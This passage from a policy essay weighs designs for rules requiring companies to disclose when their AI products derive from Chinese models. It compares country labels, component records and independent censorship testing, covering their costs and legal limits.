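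The stated aim of the Reuters plan is to discourage use, and a notice can do that by embarrassing the company, even if it doesn't help anyone understand the product. This could well work on consumer brands such as Airbnb. Its chief executive once praised Qwen openly, but the company's statement to Reuters stressed how few Chinese models it uses. A notice might have less effect on people who choose models for a living. Colville and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 292 European AI users, including developers and AI companies, in which 87 percent were willing to use Chinese models.

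Discouraging companies from using Chinese models would also be an expensive way to reduce censorship. The House committees themselves found that no American open model matched the Chinese ones on price and performance. A company that switched might also find that its new model had restrictions of its own. Llama 4 Maverick, an American model, refused every request for a flyer criticising Xi.

### The case for disclosure and the objections

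The best argument for disclosure is that it gives customers information the company already has, with little added burden. A company that builds on Qwen knows it did, but its customers can find out only through an accident like the one that exposed Composer 2 or through statistical tests that few people can run. According to the House foreword, someone can also download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products, with no requirement to disclose its origin. By the time someone discovers a problem, nobody may know where the copies are.

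A model's origin is also useful evidence when nothing better is available. In Liu and colleagues' test, Chinese models refused political requests about China far more often than American models did. A buyer who knows only that a product derives from a Chinese model has good reason to test it on Chinese politics first.

A country label is poor evidence of how a particular derivative behaves. Ito and Takaguchi's four Japanese versions of Qwen ranged from refusing nothing to refusing more than many Chinese originals did. Nous Research's Arete-27B, which repeats very little of Qwen's propaganda, would carry the same label as the original. That would be unfair to Nous Research and would weaken the incentive to repair a model, since a company that paid for retraining would get the same label as one that did nothing.

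Supporters could reply that a label only tells people where to look, which is true of a component list read by an engineer but less true of a website notice that officials have designed to shame. Most readers would take such a notice as a warning about the product and couldn't check whether it was deserved. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). That is an argument against restrictions, not necessarily against disclosure, but stigma could limit access even if the models remained legal.

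A disclosure rule meant to shame companies could also conflict with the US Constitution. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014, and again in 2015, that the government could not make companies state on their websites that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", meaning free of minerals that finance war around the Democratic Republic of Congo. The court left most of the underlying reporting rules in place. A plain statement such as "this assistant uses Qwen3-8B" would be easier to defend because it is more neutral than the one the court rejected. A notice implying that the product spreads propaganda would invite the same challenge.

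Models with mixed ancestry pose a different problem, because one country's name cannot describe them. DeepSeek's 70B student has weights from Meta and restrictions from DeepSeek, and K2-Think combines Alibaba's Qwen with training by a university in the United Arab Emirates. Even the original Chinese models may be mixed, since the House committees say that much of China's progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models through distillation. If learning from another model's answers passes on its nationality, as the defence bill's definition implies, then some of the models that Congress calls Chinese are partly American. A list of each model's ancestors and what they contributed would cover these cases.

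A rule about one country also leaves out every other source of slant. It would not cover YandexGPT, which refused many questions about Russians, or Indian products that declined to discuss Narendra Modi's democratic record. It would also miss the left-of-centre lean that Rozado found in most of the conversational models he tested. It makes practical sense to start with China, because its developers work under written censorship rules and their models are very widely used. But users may then assume that a product without a notice is neutral, which no audit has shown of any model.

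Companies may also hide which models they use. To avoid a label, they could rename the model, distil its answers into an American one or buy access from a supplier that makes few checks. The origin tests described earlier would catch some of these cases, but they struggle most with distillation and with products that outsiders can reach only through a chat window. Companies have more reason to evade a rule meant to embarrass them than one that treats every upstream model alike.

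### Three ways to design a rule

A country label, a full component record and a record with test results would give customers very different information. The differences are easiest to see with an imaginary customer service chatbot fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B.

| | Country label | Component record | Component record with censorship tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it contains | "Uses a Chinese AI model" | Each model and version in the chain, with its producer | The same, plus how the finished chatbot answered political questions |
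| Helps users choose | A little, and may mislead | Little, unless someone explains it | Most, if the results are short and clear |
| Helps buyers test | Suggests which subjects to try | Gives the model to compare with | Also gives results to check |
| Helps trace a fault | No | Yes | Yes |
| Discourages use | All products with a Chinese ancestor | Only indirectly | Mainly products that did badly |
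| Work for the maker | Very little | Moderate, with updates | Considerable, with new tests after each major change |

The country label is the least useful disclosure for everyone except an official who wants fewer companies to use Chinese models. It is easy to provide, and it could be honest if it included a note that retraining may have changed the model. But a company can post "uses Qwen3-8B" as easily as "uses a Chinese AI model", and the model's name is more useful to anyone who wants to investigate.

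A component record applies the same rule to models from every country. It works well for a bank's engineers, but the public would need a journalist or a watchdog to interpret it. Its main opponents are companies that regard their choice of model as a trade secret. Their objection deserves some weight when the record would reveal how a model was made, including its training data and methods. Naming the upstream model reveals much less. Cursor's use of Kimi in Composer 2 stayed secret for only hours, and the company later published a technical report explaining the choice. A company with a strong case for secrecy could give the full record to customers under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the names of the models.

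Only the third design tells people how the product behaves. It would distinguish Arete from Qwen, and it would also catch a restriction that the last builder had added. But test results are easy to misread. Suppose a chatbot censors none of its answers to 100 sensitive questions. If its true rate were r, the chance of this would be

(1 − r)¹⁰⁰

which falls to 5 percent when r is about 0.03. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a censorship rate of nearly 3 percent on questions of the same kind, and it says nothing about other languages. GLM-5 would have got a reassuring result in English and an alarming one in Mandarin.

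A disclosure rule that let makers write their own test would have the same weakness as China's official standard, which companies can pass by choosing easy questions. If an outside body published a fixed set of questions, makers could train their models on the answers. It would be better to publish the method and some sample questions, and have an independent tester keep the rest private and replace them regularly.

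Someone also has to decide what a good answer is, which is an awkward job for a government. A state that approves chatbots' political answers is doing what China's regulator does, whatever its intentions. The danger is smaller if the rule only requires companies to publish results and sets no pass mark. Testers can also avoid many disputes by comparing a model with itself, as Liu and colleagues did when they changed only the place named in a request. If a product helps organise a lawful petition in Ottawa but not in Beijing, a tester can report the difference without ruling on Chinese politics. Testing for soft censorship would still require judging which facts an answer needed.

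Requiring such testing for every product would be excessive. If one in 10,000 exchanges with Airbnb's assistant touched on a sensitive subject, that would be about eight a day, most of them probably about place names. A few checks on Taiwan and Hong Kong would cover most of the risk. A chatbot for schools, a news summariser or a research tool for asylum lawyers needs much more thorough tests, in every language it offers. Coding tools need tests of the software they write for different clients, which a list of political questions would not cover.

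A sensible rule would therefore require most companies to disclose only the name and version of each upstream model, whatever its country of origin, in a place where customers can find it. Business and government buyers would get the full component record. Companies whose products people use to learn about public affairs would also publish results from independent tests of the finished product, with its search tools and system prompt in place. This rule would discourage the use of Chinese models less than the administration seems to want. But it would put pressure on companies whose products actually censor, and a company that had successfully retrained Qwen could show its customers the evidence.
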